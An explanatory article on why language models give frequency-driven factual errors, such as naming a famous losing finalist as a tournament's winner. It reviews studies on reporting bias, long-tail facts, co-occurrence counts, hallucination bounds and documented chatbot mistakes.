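# Frequency-driven factual errors in language models

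## How a model can learn that two names belong together without learning who won

A frequency-driven factual error is a wrong answer that a language model gives because people often mention the wrong name alongside the subject of the question. For example, when someone asks who won a tennis tournament, the model names the famous player who lost the final instead of the little-known winner. The answer is plausible and hard to catch because the famous player did compete in the tournament. The usual explanation is that a model can learn that two names belong together from almost any text that contains both, but can learn who won only from text that gives the result.

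An *entity* is a named person, place, organisation, work or event. A *relation* is the way a fact connects two entities, such as "won", "directed" or "is the capital of". *Co-occurrence* means that two entities appear in the same document or passage, whatever the writer says about them. *Co-occurrence bias* is a model's tendency to rank a word that often appears with the subject above the correct answer. *Popularity* is how often people mention an entity or link to it, which researchers estimate from a text collection or Wikipedia.

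### How a language model learns facts

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs again until the answer is complete. Qwen3-1.7B, the small model that is the main subject of Kazei (2026), *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

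The probabilities come from training. The model receives a passage of human writing, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and computes probabilities for the last word from the words before it. If "Canberra" had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 3.9 when *p* is 0.02 and about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that reduces the penalty. Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text.

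Training doesn't mark any sentence as a fact. The penalty shrinks whenever the actual next word becomes more probable, so a model can learn any cue that helps predict it. After the words "the capital of Australia is", the next word is nearly always "Canberra", and a model can learn that. It can also learn that "Sydney" appears often in passages about Australia, far more than "Lisbon" does, because that makes many other sentences easier to predict. If thousands of documents state the capital, the specific pattern easily outweighs the general association, but if only a handful do, the model may have to rely mostly on the association.

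A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can answer from its trained weights alone. Many chatbots add *retrieval*, in which software fetches documents, for example by web search, and places them in the prompt before the model answers. *Generative AI and elections* (AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, 2023) describes how Microsoft's Bing Chat did this. The search engine ranked web pages, the system extracted snippets from them, and OpenAI's GPT-4 composed an answer with the snippets as context. Retrieval can supply facts newer than the training text, but the model still writes the answer token by token. A third of the answers that the two organisations collected about Swiss and German elections contained factual errors, and Bing Chat often attributed the error to a source that had reported correctly.

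### Why text is a poor record of events

People write about what interests them and leave out what everyone knows. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called the resulting gap between the world and its description "reporting bias". They studied programs that extracted general knowledge from text, before the era of large language models. They counted phrases in a Google collection drawn from roughly a trillion words of web pages. Writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes (603,933 times against 269,158), although American motorcyclists had 101,474 crashes in 2006 and aeroplanes had 83. An extraction program called Knext, run on another large set of texts, extracted the fact that a person may have eyes almost a million times, but the fact that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times.

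Contests show the same skew. Most races have at least as many losers as winners, yet "won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times. Neutral phrases such as "entered the race" and "ran in the race" appeared 22,512 times in total. For the Academy Awards, "won the academy award" appeared 15,098 times and "nominated for the academy award" 4,551 times.

People readily report wins, which helps a model name the winner when the winner is somebody people write about. But a star's many wins elsewhere also produce many sentences in which the star's name comes just before "won", and a model could carry that pattern over to the one tournament the star lost. This is an inference from Gordon and Van Durme's counts, since they trained no language model.

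Counting how often two names appear together also misses how the sentence relates them. Knext learned 327 times that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 times that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out that some claims of this kind may come from sentences that deny them, because "it is not the case that the Earth revolves around the Sun" still contains the whole claim. Likewise, when a rumour about a tennis player is denied, the player's name appears with the tournament's once more.

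How much of the skew a language model picks up seems to depend partly on its size. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colour of objects, which is hard to learn from text because writers tend to mention a colour when it is unusual. Earlier work had found that smaller models such as GPT-2 amplified this bias. Liu and colleagues' results suggested that much larger models, including PaLM and GPT-3, could overcome some biases caused by words appearing close together. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reviews the earlier studies more cautiously, saying that models overcome reporting bias to some extent but still reflect biases in their training text.

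### The finalist example

Suppose little-known player A beats famous player B in the final of a tennis tournament. Before the tournament, journalists write previews about B, the top seed, and columnists predict that B will win. A rumour spreads that B is injured, and B's coach denies it. After the final, even the reports of A's win have to mention B, and profiles of B mention the defeat for years. Nearly all of this text mentions B together with the tournament, but only a small part of it gives the result.

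Now add numbers. B appears near the tournament in 900 passages and A in 300, with a passage that mentions both counting once for each. Of these 1,200 mentions B has 75% and A has 25%. Every explicit statement of the result, however, names A. Let the model score each player by giving weight *w* to the explicit statements and the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, to the co-occurrence shares:

- score of A = *w* + 0.25(1 − *w*)
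- score of B = 0.75(1 − *w*)

If *w* is 0.2, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.60, so the model outputs B, the loser. If *w* is 0.5, A scores 0.625 and B scores 0.375, so the model correctly outputs A. The scores are equal when 0.5(1 − *w*) = *w*, which gives *w* = 1/3. Below one third, the model outputs B even though no passage in its training text states that B won.

More fame for B raises the threshold, but never above one half. If B's share of the mentions is *s*, and *s* is more than half, the model errs whenever *w* is below 1 − 1/(2*s*), which is about 0.44 for a share of 90%. A model that gave at least half its weight to explicit statements would therefore always name A, however famous B was, if those statements all named A. If one explicit statement in ten wrongly names B, perhaps because somebody published a result too early, the threshold in the original example rises from 0.33 to about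 0.38.

This is a toy model. No language model contains a single parameter *w*, and training does not separate statements of the result from other passages. The calculation also treats three statements that A won the same as three thousand, unless *w* grows with their number, as seems likely. A real model's answer also depends on the wording of the question, so "who won the final?" and "who played in the final?" can draw on quite different patterns.

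The simpler idea that models just repeat common words does badly when tested. *The One-Word Census* (2026) pooled the answers of 105 language models to prompts for a single word in 96 categories. The most popular answer was also the answer most frequent in ordinary text in only 14 categories. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot" but made up just 4 of 828 vegetable answers. This result is weaker evidence against the finalist example than against a theory based only on fame, because the example's 900 and 300 count mentions near one tournament rather than in text at large. But fame also failed to fully explain the choice between two scientists in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which is closer to the finalist example.

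### Documented confusions of winners and losers

A and B are hypothetical. An ideal real example would have a finished event, a result that was available in the training text, a model that names the runner-up as the winner, and some evidence of why it does so. Each published case lacks at least one of these.

The answer that looks most like the example appears in *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Asked which team won the 2022 football World Cup, a model replied that France had won the match 4–2. France lost that final to Argentina. The model also called it France's second title and the fourth in a row for a European team, after Italy in 2006, Spain in 2010 and Germany in 2014. These details all fit 2018, when France beat Croatia 4–2, and they support the paper's classification of the answer as outdated knowledge. It may be a coincidence that France was also the losing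 finalist in 2022.

Kazei's small model made errors that fit the theory better in one respect. Asked 26 questions about tennis, baseball and American football, it got 23 wrong and declined to answer three. Novak Djokovic won the men's French Open in 2023, but the model answered that Alexander Zverev had beaten him in the final. The New York Yankees won baseball's World Series in 2009, but the model answered that the St. Louis Cardinals had beaten them. Both answers connect the true winner with the right event but name it as the loser. They also get the opponent wrong, since Djokovic beat Casper Ruud and the Yankees beat Philadelphia. On history questions, the same model replaced William Howard Taft, US president from 1909 to 1913, with Theodore Roosevelt, and Willy Brandt, West German chancellor from 1969 to 1974, with Konrad Adenauer. Both substitutes had held the same office earlier, and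 the model gave its words an average probability of about 0.95. Kazei did not test whether co-occurrence caused any of these errors, the sports answers are not in the public data, and a model with 1.7 billion weights is far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

Chatbots have also announced results before there were any. Before the 2024 Super Bowl, the American football final, Microsoft's Copilot said the San Francisco 49ers had won 24–21, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Geo News (2024). The Kansas City Chiefs later won in overtime. Tech.co, in *ChatGPT Shirks Election Questions After Inaccurate Answers*, reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT had said Joe Biden won the 2024 presidential election, which had not yet taken place. People had written plenty about the contestants, but nobody could have stated the true result, so these cases show a model making up a missing answer and cannot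 show whether it would ignore a correct one.

A single document can be enough to produce the same error. In January 2025, Apple's notification summaries turned a BBC story about Luke Littler winning a semi-final into a headline that he had won the darts world championship, the BBC reported in *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. That December, a Google app reported a 27–17 victory for the Philadelphia Eagles, with invented highlights, hours before kickoff. The post linked to an accurate preview of the game, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google app hiccup jumps the gun before the Eagles-Commanders game* (2025). In both cases, the player or team and the competition were correct, but the relation between them was wrong. Training frequencies may have contributed, but nobody measured them.

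### Errors that look similar

In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) of The Washington Post had six popular chatbots write more than 3,000 guides to the US midterm elections, for addresses in every county. For an address in Wyoming, Anthropic's Claude gave the US Senate race as Curt Meier against Ana Cordova. Both were candidates in Wyoming that year, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. Claude named candidates from the right state and election but put them in the wrong race. Co-occurrence bias would produce this kind of error, but a wrong name can have other causes, and Schaul and Duncan did not establish the cause here.

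A randomly invented answer has no such link to the subject. For example, ChatGPT listed a Senate seat in Missouri that was not on the ballot. To tell a frequency-driven error from a random one, one can check whether the wrong answer has a documented tie to the subject and whether it appears with the subject more often than the right answer does. The second check needs counts from the training text, which the companies behind leading chatbots seldom release.

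Outdated knowledge was once correct. Google's AI Mode told a voter in Maryland that Representative Steny Hoyer was facing a Republican challenger, months after Hoyer had announced his retirement. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests models on questions such as "Who most recently won the Nobel Prize in Physics?", whose right answer changes every October. Old winners are often famous, so outdated knowledge and the frequency of a name can both lead a model to the same wrong answer. The result of a particular past final does not change, which makes it a cleaner test of co-occurrence.

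Some errors repeat a falsehood that was already written down. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because a small website, much of it AI-generated, had made the same mistake. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, credited the musician MJ Lenderman with 14 Grammy awards and linked to a joke post, as Futurism reported in *Shoot and Miss*. Those claims came in through retrieval, but a model can also pick up false claims in training. The introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) gives the example of the false and widely discussed claim that vaccines cause autism, which a model may absorb as a pattern. In such cases the model reproduces an existing claim, so correcting or removing the page addresses the error at its source. In the basic finalist example there is no page to correct, because nobody wrote that B won.

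## Rare facts: what happens when the supporting documents are counted and deleted

In the finalist example, explicit statements of the result probably carry more weight when there are more of them. To test this on a real model, researchers need to count the documents in its training text that bear on a question. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, then deleted some of those documents and retrained a model. Much of the later research on *long-tail facts*, which appear in very few training documents, builds on their results.

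### Counting shared documents

The researchers used five text collections, about 2.1 terabytes in all: The Pile, C4, OpenWebText, Wikipedia and the English part of ROOTS. An entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, recorded which entities appeared in each document. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

The questions came from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers counted the documents that contained both Dante and Florence. If a question contained several entities, they used the one that appeared with the answer most often. They dropped questions with a count of zero, assuming the linker had failed, so the results leave out pairs that never appear together.

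The models then answered with no documents to consult. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, got 25% of TriviaQA questions right when the training text contained about 10 shared documents per question, and more than 55% when it contained about 10,000. The GPT-Neo models followed the same trend, and so did both families on Natural Questions. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 shared documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM, which has 560 million weights.

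Famous people and places appear alongside everything more often, so Kandpal and colleagues checked whether fame could explain this pattern by also counting the documents that contained only the question's entity, or only the answer's. Across the whole set, accuracy rose with both counts. But among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy was unrelated to either count. A famous answer seems to help a model only if the text connects it to the question's entity.

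The questions about rare facts are not harder to understand, which might otherwise have explained the models' errors on them. Five people had answered some of the Natural Questions, so the researchers scored each person against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest shared documents, the opposite of the models. But they had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them, so their scores don't show how many of the answers they would remember.

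### What the shared documents contained

A document can mention both Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. To see how often the counted documents helped, the researchers drew 300 TriviaQA questions and read one randomly chosen counted document for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information but not enough. For example, one question asked which New York building designed by a certain architect was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. A page that names the architect of the Chrysler Building but omits its height would fall into the second group.

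The other 40% were no help. Most presumably mention both entities for some unrelated reason, but the linker misidentified some names, so a few may not mention both.

The check shows that a shared document often doesn't give the answer, which matters most when the count is low. If each document has a one-in-three chance of giving the answer, independently of the others, the chance that none of them gives it is 67% for one document, 30% for three and about 2% for ten. Some questions with very low counts therefore probably have no answer anywhere in the training text, and a model that gets them wrong has not failed to learn something it was shown. Web pages often copy one another, so the true chance that several documents all lack the answer is probably higher than these figures. The check also covered only one document per question, so it gives an average and cannot show whether the 33% holds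 equally for obscure pairs and famous ones.

It also limits the use of co-occurrence as evidence for a fact. Kandpal and colleagues cited earlier work showing that when the subject and object of a known fact appear together, the text often states the fact. That supports their method, because they started from the right answer and counted the documents that contained it. But it doesn't justify inferring an unknown fact from co-occurrence. In the finalist example, a program that treated the more frequent pair as the fact would identify the loser as the winner.

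### Deleting the documents and training again

Counts can only show a correlation, so the researchers ran an experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a single pass through C4. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of shared documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), drew 100 questions from each group and deleted all the shared documents for those questions, which removed about 30% of C4. They trained a second model on what remained and compared the two models on the selected questions.

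The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many shared documents. The two models scored about the same on questions with few, because the first had already done badly on those. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about well-documented facts but weak evidence about rare ones.

The experiment did not fully isolate the effect of deleting the relevant documents. Because it had less text, the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. The researchers therefore looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline would affect those questions too. A third model, trained after deleting a random 30% of C4, would have separated the two effects. A well-known pair of entities can also share a huge number of documents, so deleting them all removes much of the information about each entity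 separately. Since the general decline was slight and the drop on well-documented questions was large, the main conclusion probably still holds.

That conclusion applies only to right answers, because the researchers measured how often each model was correct and did not analyse which wrong names replaced the correct ones. Their deletions also removed explicit statements and passing mentions together, so the result can't show which of the two the first model had relied on. Showing that co-occurrence causes an error would require keeping every report that A won, deleting the previews, rumours and profiles that connect B with the tournament, and checking whether the model switches from B to A. Such a switch would be hard to explain without co-occurrence bias.

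### Larger models or a search engine

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts well. They plotted the accuracy of BLOOM models of different sizes on the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 shared documents. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of percentage points, and a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation. Extending that line suggested that a model would need more than a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) parameters to match the accuracy of people or of a strong system trained for the task. The paper's introduction gives a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) as its example, and an appendix shows that the required size varies with the models and the questions.

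Both figures are very long extrapolations. The largest BLOOM has about 300 times as many parameters as the smallest, while a quadrillion parameters is more than 5,000 times as many as the largest has, and a quintillion is more than five million times as many. Adding more text also seemed unlikely to help. The same facts were mostly rare in all five collections, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so another collection would mostly add documents about facts that were already common.

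Retrieval worked much better. When the researchers gave GPT-Neo models the 300 words of Wikipedia around the correct answer, accuracy rose sharply and the trend reversed, so that the models, like people, did best on rare facts. In a more realistic test, the models received three paragraphs found by BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. They scored higher than they had without retrieval at every level of frequency, and gained most on rare facts. BM25's own accuracy still depended slightly on how common a fact was, so the search could fail to find the text the model needed. Mallen and colleagues, who measured popularity on Wikipedia with a question set called PopQA, reached similar conclusions at about the same time and used them to decide when a model should search.

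### The argument from facts seen only once

Kandpal and colleagues measured errors on existing questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried to derive a minimum number of errors from the training text alone. They published a revised version in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

The main example is birthdays. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it is one of those 200, in which case a model trained on the other 999 has no information about that person's birthday. So the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once estimates how often the next question will be about a fact the model has never seen. This estimate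 goes back to Alan Turing.

No pattern connects a person's name to a date, so a guess about an unseen birthday is right about once in 365 times. The model could avoid the error by answering "I don't know". But ordinary training pushes it to match the training text, including how often people there admit ignorance, and a model that matches the text will usually produce a date. The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

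error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of training examples that give a fact seen only once, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. With *s* at 20%, 100 million examples and *δ* at zero, the minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million examples it is only about 8%, so the simple rule that 20% seen once means at least 20% errors holds only approximately, and only for very large collections.

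The theorem concerns errors on facts the model has never seen, and it uses the once-seen facts to estimate how many of those there are. Where every fact appears many times, as with the capitals of countries, *s* is zero and the theorem predicts no minimum error rate. The theorem applies to models that have just finished their main training. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

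The theorem sets a minimum on how many errors a model makes but doesn't predict which wrong answers it gives. It assumes that each correct answer is drawn at random from the possible ones, so it treats all 364 wrong birthdays alike. If the question is who won a tennis final and the only candidates are the two finalists, there is just one wrong answer, the term 2/*E* equals 2, and the minimum falls below zero. If the candidates are all 128 players in a large draw, the theorem does give a minimum, but it treats the famous losing finalist and a player who went out in the first round as equally likely mistakes.

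Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to a similar assumption in an earlier version of the theory, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They point out that in science, known patterns make some untested ideas more plausible than others. They trained models on materials science and genomics data with different shares of facts that appeared only once, and the models with more such facts correctly predicted more results that were missing from their training text. Similarly, favourites usually win in tennis, so a model that has never seen a result will make fewer errors by naming the favourite than by guessing at random, but its wrong answers will all be famous players.

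Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that invented references to academic work are hard to explain with the theory. A published paper tends to appear in many places, including its author's web page and other papers' reference lists, so few papers should appear only once in the training data. Models have nevertheless often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

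### Rare facts in 2026 models

Testing what a model knows requires turning search off. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) introduced 1,000 short factual questions and reported that models with search tools score almost perfectly on them. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy without tools rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first on a separate test of factual recall across economically important fields, with 68% correct.

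Such scores depend on how readily a model guesses. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. The score of a model that often declines can therefore understate what it knows. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling every model to answer regardless, and withdrew the older scores.

These benchmarks also do not sort questions by how often the answer appears in training text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) came closer, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to overall accuracy. Newer models did not measurably outperform older ones of the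 same size. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of all questions correctly, but the leading models answered only about 22–28% correctly in the most obscure tier, and Li attributes some of those correct answers to lucky guesses.

Li sorted questions into tiers by which of six reference models could answer them, and did not count training documents. Li also discarded questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This filtering makes accuracy look more closely tied to model size than it might on an unfiltered set.

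Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured frequency more directly, using the references that Kalai and colleagues found awkward. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, from subjects with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50, and checked the results against library databases. For 16 models of known size, this formula explained 60% of the variation in accuracy:

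quality = *σ*(*α* log *P* + *β* log *S* + *γ*)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, *σ* is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Because the formula adds the two logarithms, a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in size raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while a tenfold increase in publications raised it by about 0.08 across families. Smith and colleagues caution that *S* is a rough measure, since a topic with more publications also has more separate references to remember.

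Checking the old extrapolation directly would require testing a 2026 model on the same rare Natural Questions, with counts from its own training text, which leading developers do not publish. Li's results suggest that the general trend held, since knowledge still increases with model size at a roughly steady rate. The quintillion-parameter estimate looks less secure. In Li's second most obscure tier, open models gained only about 8 points for each tenfold increase in size, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 16.5% without extended reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. Li estimates its size at about 4.7 trillion parameters, though anything from 1.5 to 15 trillion is plausible. Extending the open models' straight-line trend to 4.7 trillion would give a score of about 20%.

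OpenAI may have used better data, or the model may be larger than Li thinks. But Li fits S-shaped curves, as do Smith and colleagues, and such curves rise slowly at first and then steeply. If accuracy on rare facts follows such a curve, a straight line fitted to the low scores of small models will greatly overestimate the size needed.

Models may get rare facts wrong because they fail to recall them, not because the knowledge is missing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to the answer. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning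 they could not recall 25–33%. The gap between popular and rare facts was a few percentage points in storage but often more than 25 points in recall.

The definitions widen the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. A passage of about 100 words may also help a model guess. Still, extended reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly, which would be hard to explain if the facts were absent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers, including Kandpal and colleagues, often mistook failures of recall for missing knowledge. The document counts are not enough to test this conclusion, because Kandpal and colleagues scored only one wording of each question and would have marked a model wrong if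 it had stored the answer but failed to produce it.

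## Wrong answers that appear with the subject more often than the right one

Kandpal and colleagues counted only right answers. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) checked whether each wrong answer appears with the subject in more training documents than the right answer does, as B does in the finalist example.

### Facts, counts and a program that only counts

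Kang and Choi used about 29,500 facts from LAMA, a standard test of factual knowledge. The facts cover 41 relations, such as birthplace, capital, owner and musical instrument. A template turns each fact into a sentence that ends with the answer. For the capital of Canada, the model receives "The capital of Canada is" and ranks the possible next words. It is marked correct only if "Ottawa" comes first. Kang and Choi kept only facts whose answer is in the vocabulary of every model they tested, which favours well-known countries, languages and cities.

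The tests used four models from 2021: GPT-Neo with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J with 6 billion. All four were trained on The Pile, and the co-occurrence counts come from that same training data. Each pair of names was counted once for every document that contained both, however far apart they were. Some of those documents are whole books, where two names can easily appear for unrelated reasons.

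These models weren't trained to answer questions, so they might well continue "The capital of Canada is" with "a" or "the". The researchers therefore restricted the possible answers. The loosest restriction removed only very common words, while the strictest allowed only words that correctly answer some question about the same relation.

They also tested how many facts one could get right with no language model at all. For a subject *s* and a candidate answer *c*, three simple programs ranked the candidates by:

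- the number of documents that contain *c*, which measures general popularity
- the number of documents that contain both *s* and *c*, which measures co-occurrence
- P(*c* | *s*) / P(*c*), the share of the subject's documents that contain *c*, divided by the share of all documents that contain it

With the strictest candidate list, the co-occurrence program got about 60% of the facts right, roughly the same as GPT-J. The program behaves like the toy model of the tennis final with *w* set to zero, since it ignores the meaning of the documents and picks the candidate that appears most often with the subject. A right answer on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the relation.

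But the equal scores don't mean that GPT-J works the same way. Whenever the counting program is wrong, it has picked a word that appears with the subject at least as often as the right answer does. If GPT-J followed the same rule, nearly all its errors would be of this kind, but Kang and Choi found that 38% were.

### Five errors and one invented example

The paper gives five of GPT-J's errors with their counts:

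| Question | Right answer (shared documents) | GPT-J's answer (shared documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Tim Mitchell born? | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Where was *La Promesse* created? | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Where did Yutaka Abe die? | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Who owns Bell Labs? | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| Where is Were Ilu? | Ethiopia (129) | Israel (254) |

Bell Labs comes closest to the finalist example. Google appears with it about three times as often as Nokia, the actual owner, does, which is the same ratio as between B and A. Google has never owned Bell Labs, but many engineers have worked at both. This is not a rare fact of the kind that Kandpal and colleagues worried about, since 1,744 documents mention both Bell Labs and Nokia. The researchers counted documents without reading them, so it is unknown how many of these state that Nokia owns Bell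 Labs.

The Tim Mitchell case is weaker because Kang and Choi matched names as strings of words, without using an entity linker. The 246 documents may therefore be about several men called Tim Mitchell, one of whom may well have been born in London. GPT-J could then be confusing two people rather than two relations.

In the paper's best-known example, a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada. Kang and Choi label this example hypothetical, and none of these models made the error. The example's counts, 246 for Toronto and 19 for Ottawa, are the same as those for Tim Mitchell, and an 800-gigabyte text collection surely has more than 19 documents that mention both Canada and Ottawa. Kang and Choi's slides for the paper use another hypothetical case, in which a model says that Barack Obama married Hillary.

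### How often the more frequent word wins

Kang and Choi grouped GPT-J's errors by the share of the subject's documents that also contained the right answer. The table below combines two of their results. The first two columns give averages for each group.

| Share of the subject's documents that contain the right answer | Share that contain GPT-J's wrong answer | Errors in which the wrong answer is the more frequent companion |
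|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 72% | 38% | 15% |
| 37% | 37% | 42% |
| 18% | 31% | 56% |
| 9% | 29% | 70% |
| 5% | 30% | 78% |
| 2% | 26% | 85% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |
| **All errors: 46%** | **35%** | **38%** |

Much of the rise from 0% to 95% follows from how the groups are defined. In the first row, the right answer appears in every document that mentions the subject, so no other word can appear in more of them and the result must be 0%. The errors in that row still count towards the total, so the overall figure of 38% is lower than it would be without them.

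In the last row, the right answer appears in only about 1% of the documents that mention the subject, so many wrong answers may appear with the subject more often. A model that guessed a well-known city at random might also name one of these most of the time. Kang and Choi do not report how often random guesses would do so, so readers cannot tell how much of the 95% is due to bias.

The third row is harder to explain by chance. Few cities or languages can appear in more than 37% of the documents about a subject, yet in 42% of GPT-J's errors in this group, the wrong answer appears with the subject more often than the right one.

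As the right answer's share falls from 100% to 1%, the wrong answer's share, in the second column, falls only from 42% to 26%. Under the groups' definition, a wrong answer in the last row would count as more frequent than the right one even if it appeared in just 2% of the subject's documents, but on average it appears in about a quarter of them. Kang and Choi conclude that GPT-J hardly ever produces words that seldom appear with the subject.

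This could still reflect general popularity. Words such as "France" and "English" appear in a large share of documents about almost anything, so a model that preferred common words would produce a similar column. Dividing each wrong answer's share by its share of all documents would help separate the two explanations. The researchers made that adjustment for one of their counting programs but not for GPT-J's errors. The shares also vary widely around their averages, with standard deviations of around 30 percentage points.

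In the bottom row, which covers all errors, the right answer appears in 46% of the subject's documents and the wrong one in 35%. So co-occurrence bias may explain a substantial minority of GPT-J's errors, but in the other 62% the right answer appears with the subject at least as often as the wrong one.

Kang and Choi also found that models of every size were less accurate when the right answer's share was lower. The pattern held for GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on a subset of the questions, but OpenAI has not published their training data, so the researchers used counts from The Pile instead. They analysed the wrong answers only for GPT-J.

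Co-occurrence also seems to affect how models store facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measures how well a simple linear formula approximates how a model gets from a subject to its answer. In the OLMo models, this measure correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appear together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the answer's. This helps explain why models recall frequent pairs well, but it doesn't show that they prefer a wrong answer that appears with the subject more often than the right one.

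### Debiased finetuning

Finetuning (further training) on correct facts might fix errors caused by co-occurrence in a model's original training text. Kang and Choi finetuned the models on 70% of the LAMA facts, going through them three times, and kept the other 30% for testing. Accuracy on the test facts rose substantially, but facts whose answer seldom appears with the subject in The Pile remained the hardest.

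The same was true of the facts in the finetuning set. All but the smallest model memorised most of them but still had trouble with the rare ones, even though they had just seen each answer stated three times. This is stronger evidence than the test results because the models had certainly seen these facts stated explicitly. It fits the idea that many loose associations can outweigh a few clear statements, although the models may also find unfamiliar names hard to learn for some other reason.

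The researchers then tried what they called debiased finetuning. Within each relation, they ranked the training facts by the share of the subject's documents that contain the answer, and removed the top 10%, 30% or 50%. This was meant to keep the model from doing well by choosing whatever appears most often with the subject. For comparison, they trained another model after removing the same number of facts at random.

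On the full original training set, the debiased GPT-J did better than the comparison model on rare facts and worse on frequent ones. The gain on rare facts may only mean that the debiased model had memorised more of them, because the two models were trained on different facts. When half of the facts were removed, the debiased model's training set kept nearly all the rare ones, while the comparison model's lost about half of them at random. Removing more facts greatly reduced accuracy on frequent facts and improved it little on rare ones.

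At every level of co-occurrence, the two models did about equally well on the test facts, which neither had seen in finetuning. This would be expected if the gain came from memorisation, since learning that one film was made in Belgium gives a model almost no information about where another was made. Finetuning could have taught the model to give less weight to answers that often appear with the subject, but that helps only if the model has other information about the right answer, and for rare facts it may have very little.

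### Popular names that have little to do with the subject

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, separated how popular a wrong answer is in general from how often it appears with the subject. Kang and Choi's error counts mix the two. They asked who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born, using 10,964 films, 2,157 songs and 13,309 players. They measured an entity's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page about it, and co-occurrence by how many Wikipedia documents mention both entities.

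The first version of the paper covered three models, and a revision extended it to six. They are ChatGPT (the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) and five open models from 2024: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. ChatGPT did best, getting 94% of the directors, 72% of the performers and 35% of the birthplaces right.

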